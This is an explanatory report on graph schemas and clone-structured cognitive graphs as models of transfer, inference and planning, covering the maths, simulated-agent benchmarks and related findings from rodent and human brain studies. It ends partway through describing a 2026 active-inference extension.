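# Dileep George's graph schemas as a model of transfer, inference and planning

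## How a learned map becomes a reusable schema

Graph schemas are a computational model of abstraction. An agent learns the layout of one environment as a graph, discards what each place looked like, and reuses the layout somewhere new. Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the model in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (2023). One of those colleagues, Dileep George, had earlier co-founded the AI companies Numenta and Vicarious. The model grew out of his group's theory of the hippocampus, a brain region that animals use for memory and navigation.

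Suppose someone starts work in an office block where every corridor has the same grey carpet and white doors. They can't tell from one glance at a corridor which floor or wing they are in. They would learn the building faster if they noticed that it had the same plan as one they already knew, because they would only have to find out what is where.

The problem with the corridors is called perceptual aliasing. Different places or situations produce the same observation, so the agent cannot tell where it is from that observation alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* gives the example of a robot that can only see forward and has to decide whether to back up. The right choice depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, but the view ahead is the same either way.

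### Learning the hidden graph

An agent can use its history to tell apart places that look the same. A person who has just passed the only water cooler on the floor and turned left knows which grey corridor they are in. Guntupalli and colleagues express this idea as a latent graph, a hidden network of states joined by actions, that explains the sequence of observations an agent receives. Each node stands for a place, or for a place and the direction the agent is facing. Each edge has an action and the probability that the action leads along that edge. Each node is also labelled with what the agent sees there, and several nodes may have the same label. The agent has to learn this graph from its sequence of actions and observations, without coordinates or the assumption that the space is flat.

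The hidden Markov model (HMM) is the standard tool for inferring hidden states from a sequence. It assumes that the world is in a hidden state $z_n$ at each step $n$, that the next state depends only on the current one, and that the current state determines the probability of each observation $x_n$. The model's parameters are the starting probabilities, a transition table with the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and an emission table with the probability of each observation in each state.

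A model with one state per observation loses too much context. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*. An agent sometimes sees the sequence A, C, E and sometimes B, C, D. A chain with a single state for C also gives a high probability to A, C, D, which never happens, because that state doesn't record whether A or B came before it. The solution is to split C into two clones, which are hidden states that produce the same observation but occur in different contexts. One clone of C follows A and leads to E, and the other follows B and leads to D. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2022), *Treating space as a sequence*, George made the same point with the word "bank", where one clone comes to stand for the bank of a river and another for the bank that holds money.

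An HMM with plenty of spare states could in principle discover such clones unaided, but Dedieu, Gothoskar and colleagues (2019) found in *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* that it often does not. They generated sequences from a machine with 24 internal states in which a 0 guarantees a 1 eight steps later, despite random choices in between. An ordinary HMM with surplus states missed the dependency because its extra flexibility let training settle on a poor solution. They then fixed the emission table before training, giving each symbol a set number of hidden states that could emit only that symbol. With two clones per symbol, training recovered the machine exactly.

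George and colleagues added the agent's actions to this "cloned HMM" and called the result a clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG). Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022), in *Space is a latent sequence*, changed "cognitive" to "causal" and kept the initials, so both names appear in the literature. In a CSCG the transition table becomes a transition tensor $T$, in effect a stack of tables with one table for each action. In the version that Guntupalli and colleagues use, the probability of the observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, given the actions $a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}$, is

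$$P(x\mid a)=\sum_{z}\,P(z_1)\;T_{a_1z_1z_2}\;T_{a_2z_2z_3}\cdots T_{a_{N-1}z_{N-1}z_N}.$$

Here $T_{a_1z_1z_2}$ is the probability that action $a_1$, taken in state $z_1$, leads to state $z_2$. The sum runs over every sequence of hidden states in which each $z_n$ is a clone of the observation $x_n$. Each term represents one possible route through the hidden graph, and the product multiplies the probabilities of its steps. The formula has no emission probabilities because a clone always emits its own observation.

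Training uses expectation-maximization (EM) to search for the $T$ that maximizes this probability. EM repeats two calculations until $T$ converges. The first uses the current $T$ to compute how probable each clone is at each step, given everything that came before and after. The second treats those probabilities as fractional counts, adds up how often each clone led to each other clone under each action, and takes the proportions as the new $T$.

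The A, C, E example shows how training separates clones by context. Suppose the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D are equally common, and both clones of C initially lead to D and E equally often. Random starting values give clone C1 a probability of 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B, with C2 the other way round. In the first round, training assigns C1 0.6 of the visits to C in A, C, E and 0.4 of those in B, C, D, so the new $T$ has C1 leading to E with probability 0.6. Now both the arrival from A and the departure to E make C1 more likely. Its share of the A, C, E visits therefore rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69, in the second round, and to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998 in the next three. Training begins from random numbers because the clones would never separate if the starting values were all exactly one half.

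EM uses what came after C as well as what came before it. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) uses a CSCG to map 105 locations that show only six tile colours. The paper contrasts EM's approach with the usual learning rule in active inference, another probabilistic account of perception and action. Under that rule, beliefs about the state change only as each new observation comes in, and later observations are not used to resolve earlier ambiguities.

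The method can handle a lot of aliasing. George and colleagues had an agent take 50,000 random steps in a room with 48 locations and only four colours, and the CSCG recovered the room's layout. The model had 360 hidden states, and its most likely path used 48 of them, one for each location. Large empty rooms are harder. In a 9 × 11 room with distinctive views only near the walls, the CSCG captured the edges well but could not distinguish some locations in the middle.

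Before training a CSCG, researchers must choose the list of distinct observations and the number of clones for each. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) removes part of that restriction. It replaces EM with gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and trains the CSCG together with a network that learns its own discrete codes for images. The combination recovered the layouts of four small grid worlds in which every visit to a location showed a new image of a handwritten digit. Researchers still set the number of clones per code by hand.

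### From a theory of the hippocampus to a theory of transfer

George and colleagues proposed the CSCG in *Nature Communications*, along with the strong hypothesis that the hippocampus runs a single sequence-learning algorithm that extracts relations whatever the content. They supported the hypothesis with resemblances between clones and recorded brain cells. When two routes through a maze share a corridor, a CSCG learns separate clones of the corridor for each route, much like the "splitter cells" in rats, whose firing in a shared stretch depends on the route. Clones also learned to distinguish successive laps of the same track, as some hippocampal cells do. By varying the amount of training and uncertainty, the group reproduced several forms of remapping, the reorganisation of place-cell activity when an animal's surroundings change. These results show that one algorithm is enough to generate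 such patterns, but they are weaker evidence that the hippocampus uses that algorithm, since others might generate them too.

The same paper already demonstrated transfer. The agent learned a 6 × 8 room from 10,000 random steps, then moved to a second room with the same layout but different observations. George and colleagues kept the old $T$, wiped the emission table, and let the agent relearn it from 20 steps along the edge of the new room. The model then correctly found the shortest route back to the agent's starting point through cells the agent had never visited, though it could not predict what the agent would see on the way. When the experimenters blocked that route, the model found another that was also as short as possible.

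The agent could do so much in 20 steps because it already had the transition tensor. For a room with 48 locations and four possible moves, that tensor has 4 × 48 × 48, or 9,216, entries, although nearly all of them are zero. The agent only has to find the 48 labels, and it can plan before it has found them all.

In the 2022 interview, George described schema transfer as future work and said he hoped someone would build on it. Guntupalli and colleagues did so within months. They turned the shared appearance of places into a separate component that an agent can keep or drop. They also gave the agent several stored graphs, a way to choose among them, and a procedure for joining known graphs into larger ones. Finally, they extended the model to camera images by sorting the images into clusters and using the cluster numbers as observations.

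### What the agent keeps

The 2023 paper defines its schemas in terms of three components. The transition tensor $T$ has entries

$$T_{ijk}=P(z_n=k\mid z_{n-1}=j,\;a_{n-1}=i),$$

the probability that action $i$, taken in state $j$, leads to state $k$. The clone structure $C$ sorts the hidden states into groups. States in the same group must share an observation, whatever that observation turns out to be. The emission matrix $E$ has entries $E_{ij}=P(y_n=j\mid z_n=i)$, the probability that state $i$ produces observation $j$, where $y_n$ is the discrete observation at step $n$. An emission matrix respects the clone structure if any two states in the same group have identical rows in $E$.

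A *grounded schema* is the full set $\{T, C, E\}$, a labelled graph of one particular place. Removing $E$ leaves $\{T, C\}$, an *ungrounded schema with clone structure*. For a large room, this might preserve the fact that the whole middle of the floor has one colour, but not which colour. George calls such a group of positions a slot, to which a single observation can bind. Removing $C$ as well leaves only the connections, $T$, which Guntupalli and colleagues call an ungrounded schema or simply a schema, and which this report calls a "bare schema".

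The constraint in $C$ forces clones to look alike, but it does not force states in different groups to look different, so two slots can have the same colour.

George's earlier work used "schema" differently. In *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), schemas were local cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what makes an object in a video game change position.

### Putting new labels on an old graph

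To use an old schema in a new environment, the agent needs a new emission matrix, $E$. This report calls learning that matrix rebinding, the term *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023) uses for the same operation on sequences of text. During rebinding, EM adjusts $E$ and keeps $T$ fixed, the reverse of what it did when the agent first learned its graph.

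The agent walks about and records what it does and sees. From the frozen $T$ and its current guess at $E$, it computes $\gamma_k(n)$, the probability that it was at node $k$ at step $n$ given the whole walk. It then sets the entry of $E$ for node $k$ and observation $j$ to

$$E_{kj}=\frac{\sum_{n:\,x_n=j}\gamma_k(n)}{\sum_{n}\gamma_k(n)},$$

which is the share of its (probable) visits to node $k$ on which it saw $j$. Better labels give better estimates of where it was, which give better labels again, and the cycle repeats. If the agent has kept the clone structure, it pools the visits to all the clones in a group before taking the share. The clones then get the same row of $E$, and seeing one of them is enough to label the rest.

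All this supposes that the agent has picked the right schema. To choose among several, it rebinds each one to the same walk and compares how well they predict it. The score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL),

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(n),$$

where $p(n)$ is the probability that the schema, with its new labels, gives to the observation at step $n$ in the light of the earlier ones. A schema that gives every observation a probability of 1 scores 0, and worse predictions push the score up. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The agent takes the schema with the lowest score.

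### A loop with four places

In a small example, an agent knows a loop with four places and one action, "forward", which leads from place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 back to 1. Places 1 and 3 looked the same in the old loop, so $C$ puts them in one group and places 2 and 4 each in its own group. The agent now starts at place 1 of a new loop and goes round three times, seeing red, blue, red, green on each lap.

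At the first step, the agent sees red. With the bare schema, it learns that place 1 is red but learns nothing about place 3. If it treats the three colours as equally likely for an unlabelled place, it gives red a probability of 1/3 at place 3. With the clone structure, places 1 and 3 share a row of $E$, so the agent learns the colour of both from this one observation. It then predicts red at place 3 with probability 1, two steps before it gets there.

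After three laps, the two versions agree. The starting place is known and every move is certain, so the agent's location is known at every step. It visited each place three times and saw the same colour each time. Every entry in the new $E$ is therefore 3/3 or 0/3 (with the clones pooled, 6/6 for red), every observation gets a probability of 1, and the NLL is $-\frac{1}{12}(12\times\log 1)=0$.

Suppose the agent also knows a three-place loop and tries that schema on the same twelve steps. Place 1 of this loop has to account for steps 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the other two places have to account for the rest.

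| Place in the three-place loop | Steps | Colours at those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | red, green, red, blue |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8, 11 | blue, red, green, red |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | red, blue, red, green |

Each place sees red half the time and blue and green a quarter of the time each. The best labels available are those same proportions, and they give

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\left(\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14+\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.347+0.347+0.347\approx 1.04\text{ nats per step}.$$

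Over the whole walk, the probability is $(1/2)^6\times(1/4)^6$, or one in 262,144, compared with 1 for the four-place schema. No choice of colours can make the three-place loop fit, because its connections are wrong.

Knowing the starting place lets the agent tell the four places apart even if $E$ begins with equal probabilities everywhere. If all four starting places were equally likely too, the agent would have no reason to assign any step to one place over another. EM would give all four places the same mixture of colours and stay there, at 1.04 nats, even with the right schema. Random starting values for $E$ can also break the tie.

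Keeping the clone structure $C$ gives a useful head start only when places that looked alike before look alike again. Otherwise, it can do harm. Suppose the new loop went red, blue, yellow, green. Places 1 and 3, being tied together, would each assign probability 1/2 to red and to yellow. This would add a loss of $\ln 2$ on every other step and raise the NLL to about 0.35, while the bare schema would still reach 0.

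A more serious problem is that the score doesn't penalize size. A loop with eight places also fits the twelve steps perfectly, since its second half can repeat the labels of its first. So does any loop with twelve or more places, because the agent never returns to a place and each label has only one observation to match. A longer walk would rule out a thirteen-place loop but never the eight-place one. A low NLL is therefore most informative when the candidate graphs are similar in size. Guntupalli and colleagues chose the dimensions of their two-dimensional rooms to give them similar numbers of accessible states, which makes it harder for a schema there to score best through spare capacity alone.

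## Tests on simulated agents

Guntupalli and colleagues tested their agent on two published benchmarks, where every place looks different, and then in rooms where many places look alike. Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) designed both benchmarks in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*. They had in mind an agent like a household robot that cleans the bathroom on its first day in a new home, notices the laundry hampers on the way, and goes straight to them when its owner asks for the laundry. Such an agent has to explore, remember and plan within a single visit.

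### A grid with reshuffled symbols

The Memory & Planning Game takes place on a 4 × 4 grid with a different symbol in each cell. The agent sees the symbol it is standing on and the symbol it has to reach, but not where either is on the grid. It can move in four directions or "collect", and collecting on the goal symbol earns one point. The game then puts the agent in a random cell and sets a new goal. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the next one begins with the symbols in new places. The connections between cells never change, so an agent that has learned them only has to learn which symbol is in each cell.

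The schema agent wandered at random for its first few episodes. After each one, it looked for the graph that best explained all its experience so far, and after nine episodes, or 900 steps, it had the right one. In later episodes it kept that graph and updated its emission matrix at every step. It followed an exploration routine until it was confident that a planned route would reach the goal. With the best routine, it took about 18 steps to reach the first goal, and after that its routes were as short as possible. It averaged 26.4 points per episode with that routine and 17.3 when it explored at random.

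Guntupalli and colleagues compared the schema agent with the Episodic Planning Network (EPN), a neural network that Ritter and colleagues built for these benchmarks. The EPN stores each move it makes during an episode and runs several rounds of self-attention over the stored moves, updating each one based on the others. When Ritter and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the network's activity, the decoder could recover how far each place was from the goal, and each extra round extended this to places farther away. The network had in effect learned to plan by working outward from the goal. It earned reward comparable to the schema agent's but needed more than ten million training episodes, or over a billion steps.

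The EPN's billion steps are about a million times the other agent's 900, but the two agents had different things to learn. Guntupalli and colleagues programmed their agent with how to explore, how to plan and when to collect, so it used its 900 steps only to learn one small graph. The EPN had to discover all three from reward alone, so its billion steps also went into learning how to explore and plan on graphs in general. The best exploration routine in Guntupalli and colleagues' agent was a fixed sequence (up, up, up, right, repeated four times) that visits all 16 cells, which is possible because the grid wraps round at the edges. Replacing that routine with random moves reduced the agent's reward by about a third.

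### Street View neighbourhoods

The second benchmark, One-Shot StreetLearn, is a better test of that general ability because the graph changes every episode. The agent starts in a new neighbourhood with five intersections, taken from Google Street View, and has 200 steps to reach as many goals as it can. The graphs are small, with a median of 12 nodes. Here the EPN did better, reaching 28.7 goals per episode against 21.7 for the CSCG agent.

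The EPN's score comes from tests on the south-east of Paris, which Ritter and colleagues call a held-out city. The training areas included the other three quarters of Paris, so the streets were probably less unfamiliar than that phrase suggests. The network also performed only slightly worse on neighbourhoods of seven and nine intersections after training only on neighbourhoods of five.

The CSCG agent fell behind mainly while exploring. It tried every action from every view it encountered, fitted a graph to the results, and only then began to plan. After that it took an average of 4.8 steps per goal, which is the minimum. At that rate, 21.7 goals would take about 104 steps, so exploration must have taken about half of the episode. In the last third of an episode, when little exploring remained, the EPN reached 88% of the score of an agent that knows the whole map, so the CSCG agent was if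 anything the better planner once it had a map.

The CSCG also had an easier task in one respect, because it received each street view as a unique string of characters, whereas the EPN had to learn to recognise places from pixels. Since the CSCG started from scratch in every episode, the experiment tests only how fast it can learn a small graph without aliasing, not whether schemas help. Guntupalli and colleagues suggest that schemas would help in a city with a regular street plan, such as Manhattan, but they did not test this.

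Later networks trained similarly to the EPN can also find shortcuts. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a network trained on many environments found shortcuts to reward in new ones, using moves recorded by a separate exploratory policy. So an agent can take a shortcut without a hand-designed graph model, although in that experiment, as in the 2023 ones, it did not have to work out how to explore.

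### Recognising a familiar layout

To test schema matching, Guntupalli and colleagues built six rooms in a 3D simulator, some with ledges that the agent could drop off but not climb back up. The agent could step forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers sorted its camera images into 50 clusters and trained a CSCG on each room. Then they changed the colours and lighting, let the agent move at random, and scored all six bare schemas on what it saw.

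The right schema had the lowest NLL in all six rooms, usually after 500 to 1,000 steps, though the slowest cases needed close to 2,000. The paper's main text gives about 50,000 steps for learning a room without a schema, but the supplement describes training walks of 100,000. Even the lower figure is about 25 times the number of steps in the slowest match, though picking one of six known rooms is easier than mapping an unknown one. The matching worked even though some of the learned graphs contained false connections.

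The researchers next varied room size, using five kinds of 2D room: a rectangle, a square with a hole, a U-shape, a cylinder and a torus. The cylinder and the torus are rectangles in which an agent that walks off one edge reappears at the opposite one, which applies to one pair of edges on the cylinder and both pairs on the torus. The agent learned the medium version of each room and then had to recognise small, medium and large versions with new observations. It needed at most 95 steps with the clone structure and at most 255 without it. These tests favoured the clone structure because the researchers made the new rooms by swapping the old observations around, so places that had looked alike still did.

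The researchers repeated the test with rooms shaped like ten handwritten digits, so that they were not relying on layouts they had designed themselves. The agent recognised every room within 50 steps. They also overlapped pairs of digits, such as a 2 and a 3, to test whether an agent could tell which digit it was in as it moved between them. For each stretch of 200 steps, the agent rebound both schemas and converted their likelihoods into probabilities. It chose correctly 88.4% of the time, ranging from 84.3% to 92.5% across the pairs. The researchers had told it which two digits were present, so guessing at random would have scored about 50%.

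The correct schema was among the candidates in all of these tests. Guntupalli and colleagues say an agent could also detect unknown territory by comparing likelihoods. That seems harder than choosing among known rooms, because the NLL doesn't penalize spare places.

### Joining known rooms into a larger map

An agent that knows six rooms and is placed in a building made from four of them could walk much less if it only had to find out which rooms were there and how they connect. Guntupalli and colleagues work this out in four steps.

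1. They put the six transition tensors into one large tensor, as separate blocks. Moves within a room keep their old probabilities, and moves between rooms start at zero.
2. They add possible doors. Each room comes with a list of exits (a state and the action that leads out of it) and a list of entry states. They link every exit to every entry of every other room, with equal probabilities. If the other five rooms have ten entries between them, each link from a given exit starts at 1/10.
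3. They hold this tensor fixed and use EM to learn the emission matrix from a walk through the building.
4. They hold the emission matrix fixed and relearn the tensor. Links that the agent used become stronger and the others fade. A last round of training, which counts only the single most likely path, cleans up what is left.

The method works because most of the large tensor is correct from the start. The layout inside each room is already set, so EM only has to learn what each place looks like and which of the candidate doors are real.

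In the 3D test, the agent recovered the connections of the four-room building perfectly from 10,000 steps. The model's NLL on new walks was 0.17, compared with 0.73 after 5,000 steps, when it still had several false connections. A CSCG trained without schemas scored 4.27 after 10,000 steps and 1.21 after 30,000. If the logarithms are natural, an NLL of 0.17 means that the model typically gave the next observation a probability of about 84%. A score of 4.27 corresponds to 1.4%, barely above the 1.25% expected from a random guess among the experiment's 80 image clusters.

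I think this is the strongest result in the paper, because both models learned from the same kind of walk and differed in whether they had the schemas. But the researchers supplied a great deal:

- They constructed exact schemas for the six rooms instead of using the slightly faulty ones that the agent had learned.
- They specified the exits and entries by hand. They suggest that an agent could find these itself, for instance by looking for patterns that recur across its training environments.
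- They used the agent's true position to steer it towards the connections it had explored least, because a random walk covered the building badly.
- They fitted the image clusters on the full 50,000 steps of walking that they had collected, so the 10,000-step model had some help from images outside its own walk.

The joint training that Nikzad and colleagues introduced might replace the separate clustering step. But they haven't tried reusing a learned graph, and they leave connecting the map to a planner for future work.

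### Finding the way back

Once an agent has labelled a schema, it can use the schema to plan. In the 3D demonstration, Guntupalli and colleagues put an agent that already had the combined graph in a recoloured version of the four-room building. They chose its first walk by hand so that it would see much of the building in few steps, then asked it to return to the start by the shortest route.

The agent first learned new labels from the walk. It then worked out the most likely sequence of hidden states behind everything it had seen and done. It took the last state in that sequence as its current location and the first as its goal, and searched the graph for the most probable path to the goal. As in George and colleagues' two-room experiment, the path led through an area the agent had not yet visited.

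This gets harder when the schema is the wrong size. Suppose the schema describes a corridor of six cells but the real one has nine. After five steps from one end, the agent is at the far wall according to the schema, but it is really three steps short. If the agent turns round there, its estimate of its position will be wrong all the way back, and it will attach labels to the wrong nodes.

Guntupalli and colleagues solve this by adding a chance of staying at the same node, whatever the action. They set this extra term to 0.2 times the largest entry in the transition tensor. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, a move that was previously certain has a one-in-six chance of leaving the agent at the same node. The model can then fit nine cells onto six nodes by letting some neighbouring cells share a node. The extra term can also account for reaching a wall sooner than expected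 in a room that is too small.

Sharing nodes makes the agent's estimate of its position less exact, so its first plan may fail. After carrying out a plan, the agent estimates its position again using the new observations. If it doesn't seem to be at the goal, it relearns the labels and plans again. It stops when its estimate puts it at the goal, so it can stop in the wrong place.

The researchers tested this in rectangles and in squares with a hole, with 50 walks in each test room. On each walk, the agent took up to 200 steps and repeated every random action three times, so that it went farther from its starting point and explored less along the way. As the rooms differed more from the schema, performance fell gradually, with the agent needing more plans and ending up farther from the goal. Without the added self-transitions, it never reached the goal in the larger rooms.

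### How much of the system works together

Guntupalli and colleagues describe their model as a unified system, and as the first to combine rapid transfer, perceptual aliasing, explicit graphs and planning. It is unified in that every experiment uses the same kind of graph and much the same inference. But no single experiment has one agent learn its schemas in aliased surroundings, work out where one schema ends and the next begins, join them and plan with the result. The Memory & Planning Game comes closest, since the same agent learns the graph, relabels it and plans with it, but every cell in the game looks different, so it doesn't test aliasing.

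The limits listed in the paper are consistent with this. The agent learned each schema separately, from experience the researchers had already sorted by room, and its schemas did not change with new experience. It discarded its old labels even though it might return to the same place, and it explored either at random or by a routine someone else had worked out.

Exploration has seen the clearest progress. A month after the schema paper first appeared, an overlapping team, Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), published *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*. Their agent counts how often each action has led from each node to each other node, and uses the counts to estimate how much it would learn by trying an action again. If $t$ is the unknown set of probabilities for where action $a$ leads from node $z$, the expected gain is

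$$u(z,a)=H(\mathbb{E}[t])-\mathbb{E}[H(t)],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over what the agent currently believes about $t$. For a door that the agent knows to open half the time, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero, because trying it again would teach the agent nothing. A door it has never tried has a high gain. The agent treats this gain as a reward and plans towards it, even when it is many steps away.

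This agent recovered the graph almost perfectly in grids and mazes with only one distinct observation for every ten places. A random walk almost stopped making progress in the more complicated environments. However, the agent learns every graph from scratch. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mention reusing parts of old graphs only as a possible application.

Sharma, Curtis and colleagues (2021) had already tried something closer to exploring with schemas in *Map Induction*, which Guntupalli and colleagues cite as a direction to follow. Their model cuts the explored part of a map into pieces, then flips, rotates and joins them to generate possible layouts for the unexplored part. A planner uses these layouts to choose where to search for rewards. The model predicted how people explored buildings with repeated units better than one that didn't generate such layouts. But it is given its position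 on the grid, so it avoids the problem of aliased observations that CSCGs were built to solve. The agent in *Exploring and Learning Structure* (2024) does face this problem, and it extends its map over places it hasn't visited. It finished its tasks in significantly fewer steps than a CSCG, in environments that included small square rooms and T-shaped mazes.

There has been less progress on learning schemas from an unsorted stream of experience. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) describes an architecture that first stores each experience as its own chain of states, then groups states that tend to have similar futures. This turns memories into a map as they arrive, but it does not yet decide which parts of the map are worth keeping as schemas.

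*Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues, 2026), which George co-authored, goes further on two of the limits. It tests agents on a simulated version of a navigation task used with rodents. One version of the agent learns its schema during the task. Another keeps its old sets of labels, returns to one when it fits, and starts a new set when its observations become too surprising. On a run of 40 problems with repeats, the agent that kept its labels learned faster than one that relearned them each time. The agent still receives a signal when a new problem begins, and there is only one schema. The paper leaves forming new schemas, choosing between them and combining them for future work.

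## Evidence from animal behaviour and brain recordings

Graph schemas grew out of a theory of the hippocampus. If animals reuse structure in the same way, they should learn a new task faster when it has a structure they already know. Their brains should represent that structure separately from what the animals see, and should build and reuse it by something like clones and rebinding. The evidence is strongest for faster learning, weaker for separate representation, and weakest for the mechanism. Rival theories also predict the first two.

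### New memories in a familiar place

In *Schemas and memory consolidation* (2007), Tse, Langston and colleagues trained rats to remember which of six sand wells in an arena held each flavour of food. On each trial, a rat tasted one flavour, such as banana or bacon, and had to find the well with more of it. The rats needed about a month to learn all six pairs of flavour and place. The researchers then replaced two pairs with new flavours in nearby wells and gave the rats a single trial with each. A day later, the rats dug in the right new wells.

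To test whether the rats had become better at learning pairs in general, the researchers trained nine other rats in two rooms. In one room every flavour kept its place, and in the other the flavours changed places every two sessions. The rats could remember new pairs after one trial in the stable room but not in the other. In another experiment, experienced rats learned no faster in a new room with new flavours and a different layout of wells than they had as beginners.

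Existing knowledge made new learning much faster, but the rats were adding to their knowledge of a familiar place, with its landmarks still there. A graph schema should help in a place where everything looks new and only the layout is familiar. The study didn't test this, because its new room also had a new layout.

The study also suggests that the hippocampus works with other parts of the brain. Rats without a hippocampus could not learn new pairs. When the researchers destroyed the hippocampus three hours after the single trial, the rats forgot the new pairs, but when they waited two days, the rats remembered them. Tse and colleagues concluded that the schema was probably in the neocortex, the outer part of the brain.

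### Four rewards in a loop

*A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues, 2024) provides a more direct test. Thirteen mice searched for water in a maze of nine wells arranged 3 × 3. Four of the wells gave water in a fixed order, A, B, C, D, and then A again. Each new task changed which four wells gave water but kept the loop. The earlier worked example used the same loop of four places, with colours instead of wells.

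A mouse that has just found D for the first time in a new task has never gone from there to A, but if it knows that the task is a loop, it should go to A next. On the first trial, experienced mice took the shortest route from D to A more often than chance, and more often than they returned to A too early from B or C. They showed no such difference on their early tasks. The mice's habitual routes and the distances between wells did not explain the result. This is good evidence that the mice had learned the loop structure and could apply it to new places.

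El-Gaby and colleagues then recorded neurons in the medial frontal cortex of seven mice. About 74% of the neurons tracked progress towards the next reward, and the team call these goal-progress cells. One might fire just after a mouse set out and another just before it arrived, regardless of which reward came next or how long the route was.

Many cells also preferred one stage of a task, such as the journey from B to C. When the mouse repeated a task, 78% of these cells kept their preferred stage. When the wells changed in a new task, 24% did, against 25% expected by chance. That share should have been above chance if the brain stored the loop as four abstract states and gave them new places in each task.

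A cell's timing relative to a particular step, such as getting a reward at well 1, did carry over between tasks. A cell might always fire two rewards after that step, whatever happened in between. The researchers worked out each cell's step and delay from some tasks and used them to predict when it would fire in another. 39% of the cells fired at the predicted stage, compared with 25% expected by chance. Cells with the same step also tended to fire together during sleep if they were close to each other on the loop, so the loop seems to be built into the connections between them.

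Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*, looked for something similar in people. Forty participants learned the order of the animals in one section of an imaginary zoo and planned which food pellets they would need on a tour. Each pellet had a shape and a texture. The participants then planned tours of a second section with new animals. Without their knowledge, either the shapes or the textures, depending on the participant, came in the same order as before.

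Participants were about 8 percentage points more accurate when they could reuse the old order. Early on, brain scans from those trials also showed more similar activity across the two sections in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway between the hippocampus and the neocortex. However, both sections used the same five shapes and five textures, so participants could reuse an order of familiar shapes, which is easier than attaching completely new labels to an unlabelled graph.

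### The mouse hippocampus compared with a CSCG

Unlike those two studies, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) compared their recordings with a CSCG, in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*. Eleven mice ran on a treadmill through two virtual corridors that differed only in a patterned stretch near the start. The pattern showed whether water would come at a near or a far reward zone. Most of the remaining wall was plain grey, so a mouse had to remember the pattern to know which corridor it was in. Over days and weeks, the researchers recorded thousands of neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus.

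At first, many neurons fired in several of the grey stretches. By the third session, activity differed more between stretches of the same corridor. Activity in the two corridors then diverged, usually first in the stretch before the far reward zone and later in the one before the near zone. It stayed similar at the very start and end of the corridors, which makes sense because a mouse at the start has not yet seen the pattern and one at the end no longer needs it.

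The researchers trained a CSCG with 100 clones per observation on the same task, along with several neural networks. Some common networks, including a transformer, learned to predict the next observation well but did not develop distinct activity for places that looked the same. Two other kinds of network did develop distinct activity, as the mice had, and one of them used only a learning rule that real neurons could plausibly follow. But these two separated the stretches in a different order from the mice, and the stretch before the near zone often became distinct first or at the same time. Only the CSCG consistently matched both the mice's final activity and the order in which it developed.

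The order of learning is a more informative comparison than the final state, because quite different algorithms can reach the same final state. This makes the result the best evidence so far that the hippocampus learns something like clones. But the order is an average, and individual mice varied. It is also unclear how neurons would carry out expectation-maximization, the CSCG's learning method, which reinterprets earlier steps in the light of later ones. The network with the biologically plausible rule was meant to approximate this kind of learning, but it did not reproduce the order.

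The study provides less evidence about rebinding. Three of the mice then learned the task with new patterns in place of the old ones, and they needed an average of 147 trials per pair, compared with 483 for the first pair. Their neurons fired much as before along the rest of the corridor but differently at the new patterns. If the mice had only put new labels on old states, the activity at the patterns should have carried over too. They seem more likely to have added a few states to a graph they otherwise kept, although some of the difference in activity could be a response to the sight of the new patterns.

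Sun and colleagues also lengthened the grey stretches on some trials. In the near-reward corridor, the neurons that normally fired just before the reward kept firing through the added distance. Guntupalli and colleagues' agent similarly stays at one node while crossing several cells of a room larger than its schema. But nobody ran a CSCG on the longer corridors or with the new patterns, so the resemblance remains informal.

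### Attaching a task to a map

Guntupalli and colleagues' agents reused the layout of a space when its appearance changed. In the ABCD task, by contrast, the maze stayed the same while the task's reward locations changed. George, Giovanni Pezzulo and two other researchers extended graph schemas to this case in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, posted in January 2026 and revised in October.

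The model's lower level is a CSCG of the maze, whose hidden states represent the 105 locations. Its upper level is a small graph of the task, which goes from A to B to C to D and back to A. This graph has one action, "move to the next goal", and advances only when the agent gets a reward. A "grounding likelihood" connects the two levels by giving the probability that each goal is at each location. It has the same function as the emission matrix in the 2023 model, but it links the task graph to locations on another learned graph instead of to colours or images. The model therefore learns several tasks in one maze by rebinding the same task graph to different locations.

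The agent learns the grounding likelihood by keeping a count $\alpha_{g,s}$ for each goal $g$ and location $s$. If it finds a reward at $s$ while looking for $g$, it adds 1 to that count. If it finds nothing, it adds a total of 0.05, spread evenly over all the other locations, which makes $s$ slightly less likely. With 105 locations, each of the others gains about 0.0005, so one reward counts for as much as roughly 2,000 empty visits elsewhere. To choose where to go, the agent draws a location with probability

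$$P(s\mid g)=\frac{e^{\gamma\alpha_{g,s}}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\gamma\alpha_{g,s'}}},$$

where $\gamma$ controls how strongly it trusts its counts.

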